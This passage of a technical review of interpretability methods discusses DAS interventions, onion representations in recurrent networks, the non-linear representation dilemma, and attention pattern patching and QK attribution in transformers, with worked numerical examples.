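In the last row, a control again had a similar effect. Two groups of five heads in Mistral also failed. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type, with 25 prompts for each type.

Decodability was a weak criterion in this study. The classifiers identified the type of task with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the types at least as well as the selected heads. Information about the task is apparently available in many heads, so we learn little about any one head by finding it there.

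There is also reason to expect these swaps to fail even if the heads respond to the operation. The base prompt still contains its own instruction, such as "before" or "after", and all the other heads can still read it. If the operation mainly determines where a head reads, swapping in the head's output from another prompt also brings in that prompt's content, like the copied digit in the constructed example. Quirke did not swap the attention patterns separately.

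Quirke checked whether his method could detect a transferable state when there was one. In Qwen, he used a function vector, a direction averaged over example prompts that makes the model perform a task. Adding it to prompts that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small network trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for a random direction of the same size. However, only one of three training runs produced a state that made this possible. The method can therefore work, but no positive control matches the conditions in which the language models' heads failed, so Quirke does not claim that the models lack a transferable state.

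When information changes the answer, a failed swap almost never means that the information is missing from the model, because in a standard transformer, swapping a complete layer between aligned prompts transfers the whole effect. The model may, however, lack a separate variable for the operation that a researcher can move from one prompt to another. To show that this variable is missing, a researcher would have to test other heads, feed-forward blocks and combinations of them, using a method known to find such a variable under the same conditions.

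## What if information is stored in magnitudes, and would non-linear tests find it?

A DAS swap can fail even when the researcher has chosen the right variable and site, if the network stores several variables in a form that no rotation can separate. The clearest example comes from small recurrent networks without attention, which store the tokens of a sequence along shared directions and mark each token's position by the size of its contribution.

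### A sequence in one vector

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat sequences of one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a special token marks the end of the input, the network has to output the sequence, receiving each token it outputs as its next input. When the special token arrives, all the network's information about the sequence has to be in one state vector. The researchers varied this vector's size from 48 to 1,024 numbers. Networks of size 48 repeated 95 per cent of new sequences without an error, those of size 64 repeated 97 per cent, and larger ones repeated practically all of them.

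The researchers first supposed that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that learns both the rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to which position. The swaps worked every time at size 1,024 and never at size 64.

They then supposed that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. For "b d a c", the pairs are "b d", "d a" and "a c". This would suit a network that receives its own output, because after printing "d" it can look up the pair that begins with "d". To change one token, the researchers had to swap both pairs that contain it. These swaps worked well at size 256 and above, about half the time at size 128, and almost never at size 64.

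Their last hypothesis was that position determines scale. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the expected sequence:

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap, pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scale-based edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

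The scores near zero could also mean that DAS does not work on such short vectors. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained further GRUs that received blank tokens instead of their own output while repeating the sequence. At size 64, these networks also solved the task, and swapping pairs in them worked in 95 per cent of cases. DAS can therefore find a linear code in a vector of this size if the network has one. The check is inconclusive at size 48, because swapping pairs worked in only 18 per cent of cases and the network itself had trouble with the task.

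### Onion representations

The idea of a scale-based code came from the GRU's gates. At each step, a gate sets how much of its old value each entry of the state keeps and how much of the new input it mixes in. At size 1,024, the gates of different entries close sharply at different times, so each token is stored in its own group of entries. At size 64, all the gates close gradually and together, which gives each token a smaller scale than the one before.

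Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network can read a token only after removing the ones outside it. They built a toy model in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. If "a", "b" and "c" each have their own axis, the sequence "b a c" gives the vector (0.4, 1, 0.16). The largest entry belongs to "b", so the model outputs "b", receives it as input and subtracts it. This leaves (0.4, 0, 0.16), so the model outputs "a" next, and then "c". Each scale must be less than half the previous one, so that all the later tokens together cannot outweigh the current one.

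No linear swap can exchange just the second token in this code. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the directions of the two letters, changing the second token from "a" to "b" changes the vector by $0.4\,(e_b - e_a)$, and making the same change to the first token changes it by $e_b - e_a$. DAS multiplies the difference between the source and base vectors by a fixed matrix. To exchange only the second token, this matrix would have to preserve $0.4\,(e_b - e_a)$ and map $e_b - e_a$ to zero. No matrix can do both, because one vector is a multiple of the other.

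A linear probe for the second token fails too. It would need a larger weight on the entry for "a" than on the entry for "b" to tell "a a c" from "b b c", but a smaller one to tell "b a c" from "a b c".

The scale-based edit avoids the problem because the researcher specifies the position and both tokens. It replaces the old token at position $j$ with a new one by adding

$$s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

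where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The researchers learn the token vectors $e$ and the scaling vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ while keeping the network frozen. In the toy example, replacing the second token of "b a c" with "b" means adding 0.4 × (−1, 1, 0), which gives (0, 1.4, 0.16). The model prints "b b c" from this vector.

At size 64, the learned edit worked in 87 per cent of cases. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential part, it worked in only 21 per cent. This drop is good evidence for a code based on scale. The edit also worked at size 1,024, but that is weaker evidence because linear swaps work perfectly there. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit works at that size because a mixture of decay rates across the entries can imitate gates that close sharply. A researcher who tried only the scale-based edit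 would therefore have thought that networks of all sizes use onion codes.

Replacing the linear probe with a non-linear one hardly helped. On the state vectors of size 64, the probes recovered the sequence with these accuracies:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.04 |
| Recurrent network without its own output as input | 0.25 |
| Recurrent network with its own output as input | 0.98 |
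| Probe that removes one scaled token at a time | 0.97 |

The feed-forward probe is non-linear, but it has to output the whole sequence at once, whereas the successful probes use each recovered token to find the next one.

A linear swap can work even when information is stored as a magnitude. In the constructed example with an anchor token, the count was also a magnitude, and the swap worked perfectly because nothing else used the count's direction. Onion codes are difficult to swap linearly because several variables share the same directions at different scales.

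### Could attention read an onion code?

The failures in the number-matching task had a different cause. The shallow transformers did not carry a count forward in the vector that the researchers swapped. Although they did not test it, Csordás and colleagues expect that onion codes can also arise in transformers, because a language model has to fit a very large number of features into a comparatively small residual stream.

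The architecture at least allows information to be stored in magnitudes. A head reads a normalised copy of the residual vector, and normalisation divides all entries by the same number, so it preserves the relative scales of the tokens. Suppose a head's query is proportional to (0.4, 1, 0.16), and three earlier positions have keys along the axes for "a", "b" and "c". With scores of 4, 10 and 1.6, the head puts 0.997 of its weight on the position with "b". If a later layer subtracts "b" from the vector, the scores become 4, 0 and 1.6, and a similar head puts 0.90 of its weight on "a". A linear swap of the second token would fail here for the same reason as in the toy model.

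This arrangement would need a new layer for every token it removes, unless the model writes out the tokens one by one. Csordás and colleagues also point out that onion codes suit reading a sequence in order and cannot serve as a general memory. A transformer also has less need for such a code, because its heads can attend to the original tokens' vectors.

### Changing direction or length in Pythia

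The length of the whole residual vector is a simpler kind of magnitude. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared changing a vector's length with changing its direction. Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model. They altered the vectors at all positions in layers 8 to 15 and measured how much the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) increased on 281 Wikipedia sentences.

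A small rotation and a large rescaling are not comparable, so they matched the distance that each change moves the vector. To move a vector $h$ by a distance $\delta$, they either multiplied it by $1 \pm \delta/\|h\|$ or rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right)$$

The vectors in these layers typically have a length of 15 to 25. Moving a vector of length 20 by a distance of 5 means multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating it by about 14 degrees. Without any change, the loss was 4.107. It rose by these amounts:

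| Distance | Changed direction | Changed length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 |

Given the architecture, we would expect the large gap at small distances. Layer normalisation removes a change of length before any block processes the vector, but a change of direction reaches the queries, keys and values. Changing the length still has an effect because it alters the vector's size relative to what later layers add to it. Rotation also grew more than rescaling through the network. Both changes started at a distance of 5 in layer 8, but by the last layer the rotated vectors were 123.8 from their unmodified values and the rescaled ones were 38.9 away.

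To measure how much of the damage passes through attention, Vardhan and Teja saved the attention outputs from an undisturbed run and inserted them into the disturbed run. At a distance of 5, this removed 28.4 per cent of the added loss from changed direction and 15.2 per cent of the added loss from changed length. In their introduction they describe this as repairing attention patterns, but restoring the outputs undoes changes to both the attention weights and the value vectors. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the damage came from attending to the wrong positions.

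They ran a similar repair on the layer-normalised vectors and tried the attention repair on other models:

| Model | What they restored | Recovery, changed direction | Recovery, changed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Pythia-410M | normalised vectors | 13.7% | 29.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | attention outputs | 23.8% | 2.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | attention outputs | 27.0% | 34.4% |

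Vardhan and Teja interpret the Pythia-410M results as evidence of two partly separate pathways, with direction acting through attention and length through normalisation. This is hard to accept as it stands, because attention reads only normalised vectors. Restoring those vectors in a layer also restores its attention output, so the normalisation repair should include everything the attention repair does in the same layers. Yet when direction was changed, the normalisation repair recovered only half as much. The attention repair may have extended beyond layer 15, or the normalisation repair, by also restoring the feed-forward blocks, may have prevented them from correcting part of the error. In either case, the percentages don't measure how much of the damage passes through each of two separate pathways.

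The contrast also depends on the model. In OPT-1.3B, restoring attention helped more after a change in length than after a change in direction. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses a different kind of normalisation, changing the length did about five times as much damage as changing the direction at small distances. The study is a preprint and used five random seeds. Its rotations were in random directions, which may not resemble those that carry any particular feature.

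A part-of-speech probe can miss how much a model's grammar depends on the length of its vectors. A probe given only a vector's direction identified the token's part of speech with 81.6 per cent accuracy, while one given only its length reached 29.7 per cent, compared with 16.7 for chance. But changing the length did more harm to the model's grammar. When the vector was moved a distance of 5 by changing its length, the model's accuracy at choosing between verb forms such as "run" and "runs" fell from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent. Moving it the same distance by changing its direction lowered accuracy only to 87.9. Vardhan and Teja attribute the effect to a link between a token's length and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, but the correlation is only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in length.

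None of this tests for onion codes, because multiplying a vector by a constant leaves the relative scales inside it unchanged. A model could therefore have an onion code and still be insensitive to changes in the vector's length.

### From rotations to general linear maps

If a rotation can't separate the variables, a researcher can try a more flexible alignment map. Grant and colleagues call the usual rotations orthogonal alignment functions and compare them with general linear ones. The difference matters when the variables lie along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a network stores two variables $a$ and $b$ in a vector with two entries:

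$$h = a\,(1, 0) + b\,(1, 1)$$

The base has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its vector is (1, 0). The source has $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, so its vector is (2, 2). If we transfer only $b$, the result should be (3, 2).

An orthogonal swap has to read and write along the same direction. Using (0, 1) gives (1, 2), which has the correct $b$ but changes $a$ to −1. Using (1, 1) gives (2.5, 1.5), which keeps $a$ at 1 but makes $b$ 1.5 instead of 2. No other direction works either, because the correct result, (3, 2), requires adding a vector longer than the difference between the source and the base, and an orthogonal swap can't do that. A general linear map can produce (3, 2) by reading $b$ from the second entry and writing it along (1, 1).

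This extra freedom raised the IIA for some recurrent counting networks, but it did so for two different programs at once. It doesn't help with onion codes, because the argument against swapping the second token applies to any fixed matrix, whether or not it comes from a rotation. Only a non-linear map can separate tokens that share the same directions.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS also works with a non-linear alignment map, provided that the map is invertible. But a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any causal model fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any network and any causal model of its task, some invertible map gives a perfect IIA, if five conditions hold:

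- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs lead to different activations.
- In every layer, suitable activations exist for every possible answer.
- The layers have room for the causal model's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For example, suppose a network has to decide whether two numbers are equal, and one of its layers contains only copies of the two numbers. A researcher proposes that this layer already stores a variable for equality. The map gives each pair of numbers two new coordinates, one for whether the numbers are equal and one that identifies the pair. If the base is (2, 7) and the source is (3, 3), swapping the equality coordinate produces "equal" together with "the pair (2, 7)", a combination that no input has. The map still has to translate this combination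 back into an activation, which can be any unused one for which the network answers "equal", such as a point very close to (2, 2).

The network's output then matches the prediction for every pair, even though the layer contains only the two numbers, because the alignment map compares them. In general, a map of this kind works like a lookup table with an entry for every input, so different inputs must have different activations.

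Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers meet this requirement almost surely if we consider the activations at all positions of a layer together. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues gives a similar result for a single vector, even after training. The constructed example with four digits showed that a head output does not always meet the requirement.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and a researcher still has to find it by training on a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested maps built from reversible neural networks. Each layer changes one part of the vector using the other part, and a second calculation can undo the change exactly.

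They first repeated the experiment on whether two pairs of objects match, where a rotation had worked in the first layer but not in the third. With a non-linear map, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. Their most complex map also reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in the first layer of an untrained network. However, for a causal model that needed a copy of the first object, the IIA stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this variable.

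The second experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The texts introduce two people, for example Juana and Kristi, and later say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The causal model has one variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first or the second person. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve this task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of its training, including before the first step. IIA was also nearly perfect on untrained models of the other sizes.

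The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task and so fail its last condition. The results on them are a separate, empirical finding, and a more worrying one in practice. An untrained network can't have learned to use the order of the names, so a perfect score on it must come from the alignment map and whatever information about the input the random layers preserve.

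Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss variables that the network uses, while an unrestricted non-linear map can find variables that it does not use. The IIA followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress on the task more closely with rotations, which seems to favour the linear map. But even with rotations, the IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't give a formal argument for their preference.

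### Limiting what a map can do

The scale-based edit of Csordás and colleagues is also non-linear, but far less flexible than a reversible network. At size 64, it has a vector of 64 numbers for each of the 30 symbols and four scaling vectors, or 2,176 numbers in all. A rotation in 64 dimensions has about as many free parameters (2,016). The edit succeeds where the rotation fails because the researchers gave it a better-suited form, based on what they had seen in the gates.

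The scale-based edit also failed often in the GRUs of size 64 that did not receive their own output, working in only 41 per cent of cases, while swapping pairs linearly worked in 95 per cent. A map that scores well on one kind of network and poorly on another gives some information about how they differ. But the eight-layer map for the Pythia models scored almost the same before and after training, so its score gives little information about what the model learned.

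Sutter and colleagues found that their map had a low IIA when the test texts contained names that had not occurred in its training data. The map may have learned how to make the model produce particular names instead of learning a general variable for their order. Testing on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this failure. An untrained network with the same architecture is another useful control, since a map that works just as well on it provides no evidence about what the trained network has learned.

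A more flexible map also doesn't help if the test intervenes at the wrong site. In the number-matching transformers with rotary encodings, even replacing the whole vector at a response token rarely changed later behaviour, so a non-linear map at that site could transfer a running count only by creating vectors that don't occur in ordinary runs. When where a head attends depends on both a query and a key, a map applied only to the query lacks the information needed to transfer the attention pattern. A non-linear map over both could represent it, but the same dilemma would apply.

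### Does a linear interface require a linear code?

The dilemma would matter less if transformers had to store information linearly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture requires this for many features. Attention heads copy information by multiplying value vectors by a fixed matrix, and the model's last step computes next-token scores in the same way. The paper calls these steps linear interfaces. Its invariant subspace theorem states that if the model reads a feature through such an interface, the relevant information lies in the same subspace for all texts.

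The proof is short. If the interface reads the feature along a direction $w$, its reading for a text $c$ with activation $h(c)$ is

$$o(c) = w \cdot h(c)$$

Two texts with the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The component along $w$ therefore contains everything relevant to the feature, and $w$ is the same for every text.

The conclusion is correct, but it follows mostly from the definition. The theorem applies only to features that the researchers call communicable, which a fixed linear function must be able to recover in every text. It therefore explains why a linear probe works on such features, but it doesn't show that any particular information must be communicable.

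Passing through a linear interface is also different from being readable there. If an attention head multiplies the onion vector $e_b + 0.4\,e_a + 0.16\,e_c$ by its matrix $W_{OV}$, the result is

$$e_b W_{OV} + 0.4\,e_a W_{OV} + 0.16\,e_c W_{OV}$$

The head gives the tokens new directions but keeps their relative scales, so it moves the onion code to another position without decoding it. A later non-linear block could then decode it. The GRUs of Csordás and colleagues use this code even though their output layer is linear. At each step, the token about to be output fits the theorem, while later tokens are still in the inner layers of the onion.

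An experiment by Saurez and colleagues supports their point about readers but also shows its limits. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. This network was correct about 95 per cent of the time, but a linear probe on the same vectors was correct only about 20 per cent of the time. With some random seeds, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe worked too. So when the next component is non-linear, a transformer can hold an answer in a form that a linear probe reads badly. The feed-forward blocks in a language model are non-linear components of this kind, although each begins with a linear step.

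They also found that many categories do have stable directions in the outputs of attention heads. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vector for a class name such as "France" with the average vector for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On the four datasets for which they plot individual heads, the name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of heads. This is evidence about the information heads copy, but it doesn't show which tokens they attend to.

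The theorem covers queries and keys only in part. Each of them is a linear function of a residual vector, which might suggest that attention reads its inputs through linear interfaces as well. We can write the score that the reading position $i$ gives to position $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = x_i \cdot w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

For a fixed $x_j$, this reads $x_i$ linearly along the direction $w_j$, as the theorem requires. But $w_j$ depends on the vector at position $j$, which usually changes from text to text.

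With a causal mask, the first token can read only itself, so if every text begins with the same special token, the vector at that position is always the same. The score a head gives this token is then a linear function of the normalised vector at the reading position, with the same direction $w_1$ for every text. (With rotary encodings, the direction also depends on the distance between the two positions.) A linear probe could therefore predict this score exactly, but it could not predict the attention weight equally well, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

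In the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and, in some models, its position. Without positional information, each type of token has one fixed direction along which a head reads how strongly to attend to it. In deeper layers, the same word can have a different vector in every text, like the "a" that held information about Zambia. So no fixed direction at "Ivory" determines how strongly a head attends from there to "a". Saurez and colleagues note that features acting through queries and keys may lack the invariance they prove for other features.

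## How can an attention pattern be tested directly?

Tests on vectors can miss the cause of an attention weight, but researchers can change the attention weights directly and observe how the network's behavior changes.

### Pattern patches and output patches

Suppose a head has the attention pattern $A_{\text{base}}$ and the value vectors $V_{\text{base}}$ in the base run, and $A_{\text{source}}$ and $V_{\text{source}}$ in the source run. Without an intervention, the head output in the base run is $A_{\text{base}}V_{\text{base}}$. Two patches replace it:

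$$\text{pattern patch: } A_{\text{source}}V_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{output patch: } A_{\text{source}}V_{\text{source}}$$

After a pattern patch, the head reads from the same positions as in the source run, but the content at those positions comes from the base text. An output patch also brings in the source text's content at those positions. The two texts must be aligned token by token, as when swapping a whole layer.

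*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* uses a task in which the two patches should give different answers. It studies three small looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Each has two layers with four heads per layer. The network reads ten arrows between nodes, a start node and a number of steps, then answers with the node it reaches by following the arrows for that many steps. After six loops, the researchers applied a learned linear map to the state at every position. With this map, one more loop advanced the walk by exactly one arrow. In that loop, they patched a single second-layer head at the answer position.

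| Run | Current node | Relevant arrows in the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | C | C → D | D |
| Base | A | A → B and C → E | B |

The source run's pattern puts attention on the arrow that starts at C. In the base text, that arrow leads to E, so a pattern patch should change the answer from B to E. An output patch should change it to D. E is a demanding prediction because neither run gives that answer without a patch.

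The researchers ran a similar test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model they had fine-tuned to follow a letter through sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob". They patched sixteen attention heads in the last of four loops.

| Model | Pattern patch gives E | Output patch gives D |
|---|---|---|
| Small graph networks | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 71.1% | 93.8% |

In Ouro's 256 test pairs, the pattern patch never produced D. The controls also support the interpretation. Patching the patterns of sixteen other heads from the same layers left the base answer unchanged in 251 pairs. Patterns from the wrong loop never produced E, but they led to an answer other than B, D or E in 116 pairs. A badly matched pattern can thus disrupt the network without redirecting it, so a drop in accuracy after a pattern patch is much weaker evidence than a specific new answer.

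A second experiment kept the text the same and changed only the learned map. One map made the small networks advance by one arrow, and another made them advance by two. In all second-layer heads and at all positions, the researchers replaced the attention patterns from the one-arrow run with those from the two-arrow run. This raised the share of two-arrow answers from 0.1 to 65.9 per cent. The opposite patch raised the share of one-arrow answers from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent.

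In Ouro, the map had its effect almost entirely through the attention patterns of the sixteen heads. The model answered none of 256 eight-step questions correctly without the map and 251 with it. When the run without the map was given the sixteen heads' patterns from the run with it, the model answered 248 correctly. Swapping only those heads' value vectors gave no correct answers. The map is a linear change to the residual stream at each position, so in this case a linear edit works by changing where the heads attend.

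The small networks gave a weaker result in the same test. Attention patterns from the run with the one-arrow map raised accuracy from 39.2 to 61.6 per cent. The map itself raised it to 99.7 per cent, so it must also affect accuracy by means other than attention patterns. The researchers picked these three networks because their intermediate answers sometimes advanced by one arrow and sometimes by two, so other training runs could behave differently.

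### Splitting a change in the head output

Pattern and output patches correspond to an exact split of the difference between two runs. If the weights change from $A_{ij}$ to $A'_{ij}$ and the value vectors from $v_j$ to $v'_j$, the head output changes by

$$\Delta o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\,v_j + \sum_{j \le i} A'_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the attention weights while keeping the old value vectors. The second is the effect of changing the value vectors while using the new weights. A pattern patch adds only the first sum to the base output, while an output patch adds both.

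The split has an arbitrary element. In the three-token example, let the weights change from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.259, 0.705, 0.035) while the first value vector doubles from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The head output changes by (−0.092, 0.460), and we can divide this in two ways:

| Changed values read with | Part from the weights | Part from the values |
|---|---|---|
| new weights | (−0.351, 0.460) | (0.259, 0) |
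| old weights | (−0.757, 0.460) | (0.665, 0) |

Both rows add up to the same total. They differ because the first position lost weight while its value vector grew, and the effect of this interaction can't be assigned to either change alone. For very small changes, the interaction is negligible. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) uses this to divide the derivative of a head output into three parts, which pass through the values, the query and the keys.

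*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the exact split to language models that report changes to their own activations. Each prompt listed ten labelled words. In some runs, the researchers added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of these words. They computed the vector from the model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. The text stayed the same, and the model had to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer. For concepts that had already worked well in a screening test, the models named the correct position in 44 to 66 per cent of altered runs, averaged over six sets of labels.

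A search through the middle layers found 32 heads per model that strongly influence whether the model reports any position at all. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads. In the altered runs, they subtracted one part of the change in the gate heads' outputs, or both parts, and measured how often the model still named the correct position:

| Model | Nothing removed | Without changed weights | Without changed values | Without either |
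|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 38.8% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 74.1% | 13.9% | 2.6% |

The changed values seem to matter far more than the changed weights, but Zou and colleagues count the interaction between the two as part of the values. If the injection makes a gate head attend more to a position whose value vector has also changed, the extra contribution appears in the values column even though it needed the extra attention. Their other measurements make such an interaction plausible. For concepts that the models located more accurately, the main components of the value change were at most 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, but up to 3.85 times as well aligned with the head's attention weights. The table therefore doesn't show that the gate heads' shifts in attention are unimportant. To show that, a researcher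 would have to remove the interaction separately.

### Forcing attention to a chosen position

Zou and colleagues also set attention weights by hand. In a later layer of each model, they found one or two "router heads" that help select which position the model reports. When the researchers changed the word at one position, these heads attended more from the end of the prompt to the token just after that word.

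To test whether this attention determines the answer, the researchers altered one position and forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different one. They set the weight on that token to 1 and all other weights to 0, without changing the value vectors. They tried all 90 pairs of different positions. These are the answers, averaged over the six sets of labels:

| Model | Position the heads attended to | Altered position | Another position | "None" |
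|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 5.5% | 30.8% |

Qwen and Llama mostly output the position that the router heads read from, although the researchers had changed nothing there. The value vector at that token must therefore help to identify the position or its label even in an ordinary run, and the attention pattern selects which of the ten value vectors to copy. The effect also appeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, so it does not depend on a fixed link between, say, the third position and the label "2".

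The result for Gemma is weaker. With digits in their normal order, it gave the altered position more often than the position its router heads attended to (46.7 against 35.5 per cent). Other heads in Gemma may also pass on the altered position.

The router heads don't fully determine the answer in the other two models either. When the researchers used the router heads' outputs from an altered run but restored the gate heads' outputs to their values from an unaltered run, all three models answered "none" in more than half of the trials.

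A weight of exactly 1 is unnatural because a softmax over several positions never produces it. A head that normally puts most of its weight on an attention sink with a short value vector may also produce a much larger output than usual. The experiment shows that the heads can redirect the answer, but it may exaggerate how strongly they do so in ordinary runs.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes a milder intervention, which adds $\log \lambda$ to the attention score of the chosen tokens before the softmax. For a single token, the new weight is

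$$A'_{ij} = \frac{\lambda A_{ij}}{1 + (\lambda - 1)A_{ij}}$$

With $\lambda = 4$, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.308, and every other weight is multiplied by 0.769. The result is still a softmax pattern, and the researcher can raise $\lambda$ gradually to see when the answer changes.

Researchers can remove a position before or after the softmax. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, sets the scores of blocked positions to the most negative value available, so the softmax redistributes their weight to the remaining positions. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) sets the contributions of selected positions to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged.

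In the original three-token example, the head output is (0.575, 0.245). Blocking position 1 before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.731 and 0.269, which about triples the second entry and makes the output (−0.269, 0.731). Removing position 1's contribution after the softmax gives (−0.090, 0.245), with the second entry unchanged. A large effect from blocking can therefore come from the increased weight on other positions, as it does when the blocked position is a sink.

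### Did the query or the keys change the pattern?

Changing a pattern can show what it does, but it doesn't explain why the head formed that pattern. The explanation has to start with the scores. If the query changes from $q_i$ to $q'_i$ and the key at position $j$ from $k_j$ to $k'_j$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{q'_i \cdot (k'_j - k_j) + (q'_i - q_i) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The first part comes from the key and the second from the query, with the interaction again counted in the first. Zou and colleagues removed each part from the gate heads' scores in their altered runs:

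| Model | Nothing removed | Without the query part | Without the key part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 83.1% | 58.2% |

We would expect the keys to matter more here, because the researchers altered an earlier word and the gate heads attend from the end of the prompt. The size of the key change also poorly predicted its effect, since a key can change a lot without affecting the score if the change is perpendicular to the query. For concepts that the models located well, the largest component of the key change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts, but the query responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly.

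A researcher can also swap the keys between runs, but in many models several heads share one set of keys. In the model examined in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, four heads share each set, so overwriting the keys would change the patterns of all four. The paper's key patch instead recomputes a single head's scores from the target run's query and the source run's keys, leaving the shared keys unchanged.

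### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Knowing that a key caused a high score does not show what information the head selects for. To investigate this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a method called QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, on the residual stream of each layer. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

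Suppose the reading position contains features $f_a$ with strengths $p_a$, and the position it might read from contains features $f_b$ with strengths $g_b$. Because the score is linear in each of the two vectors separately (bilinear), it becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b p_a\, g_b\; f_a W_{QK} f_b^{\top}$$

Constant terms and the part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce add similar terms, and with these included the sum exactly equals the attention score. The researcher then sorts the terms by size to see which pairs of features contributed most to the score.

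Kamath and colleagues choose which heads to examine by calculating how much each head contributes to one feature's influence on another in the next layer. This contribution is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the head's $W_{OV}$ turns the first feature into the second. Their earlier diagrams of a model's computation took attention patterns as given, so the diagrams could show that the model copied a word but not why it attended to that word.

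Several feature pairs can contribute independently to the same attention score. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" at the second "Mary" interacts with a feature at "Sue" that marks it as the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact across the same two positions. Mixed pairs, with one feature from each interaction, contribute little. Because the head makes at least two separate comparisons, a single fixed direction at the reading position could not describe what it attends to.

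The method explains scores, though, and the pattern also depends on competition between positions. Suppose a text mentions Sally and Bob. A pair of features for names in general adds 4 to both scores, and a pair for aunts' names adds 1 to Sally's score only. The general pair is the largest term in Sally's score, but it doesn't change her weight relative to Bob's, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The smaller term makes Sally's weight 2.72 times Bob's. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but they still have to find the important competitors by hand.

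### Induction and multiple choice

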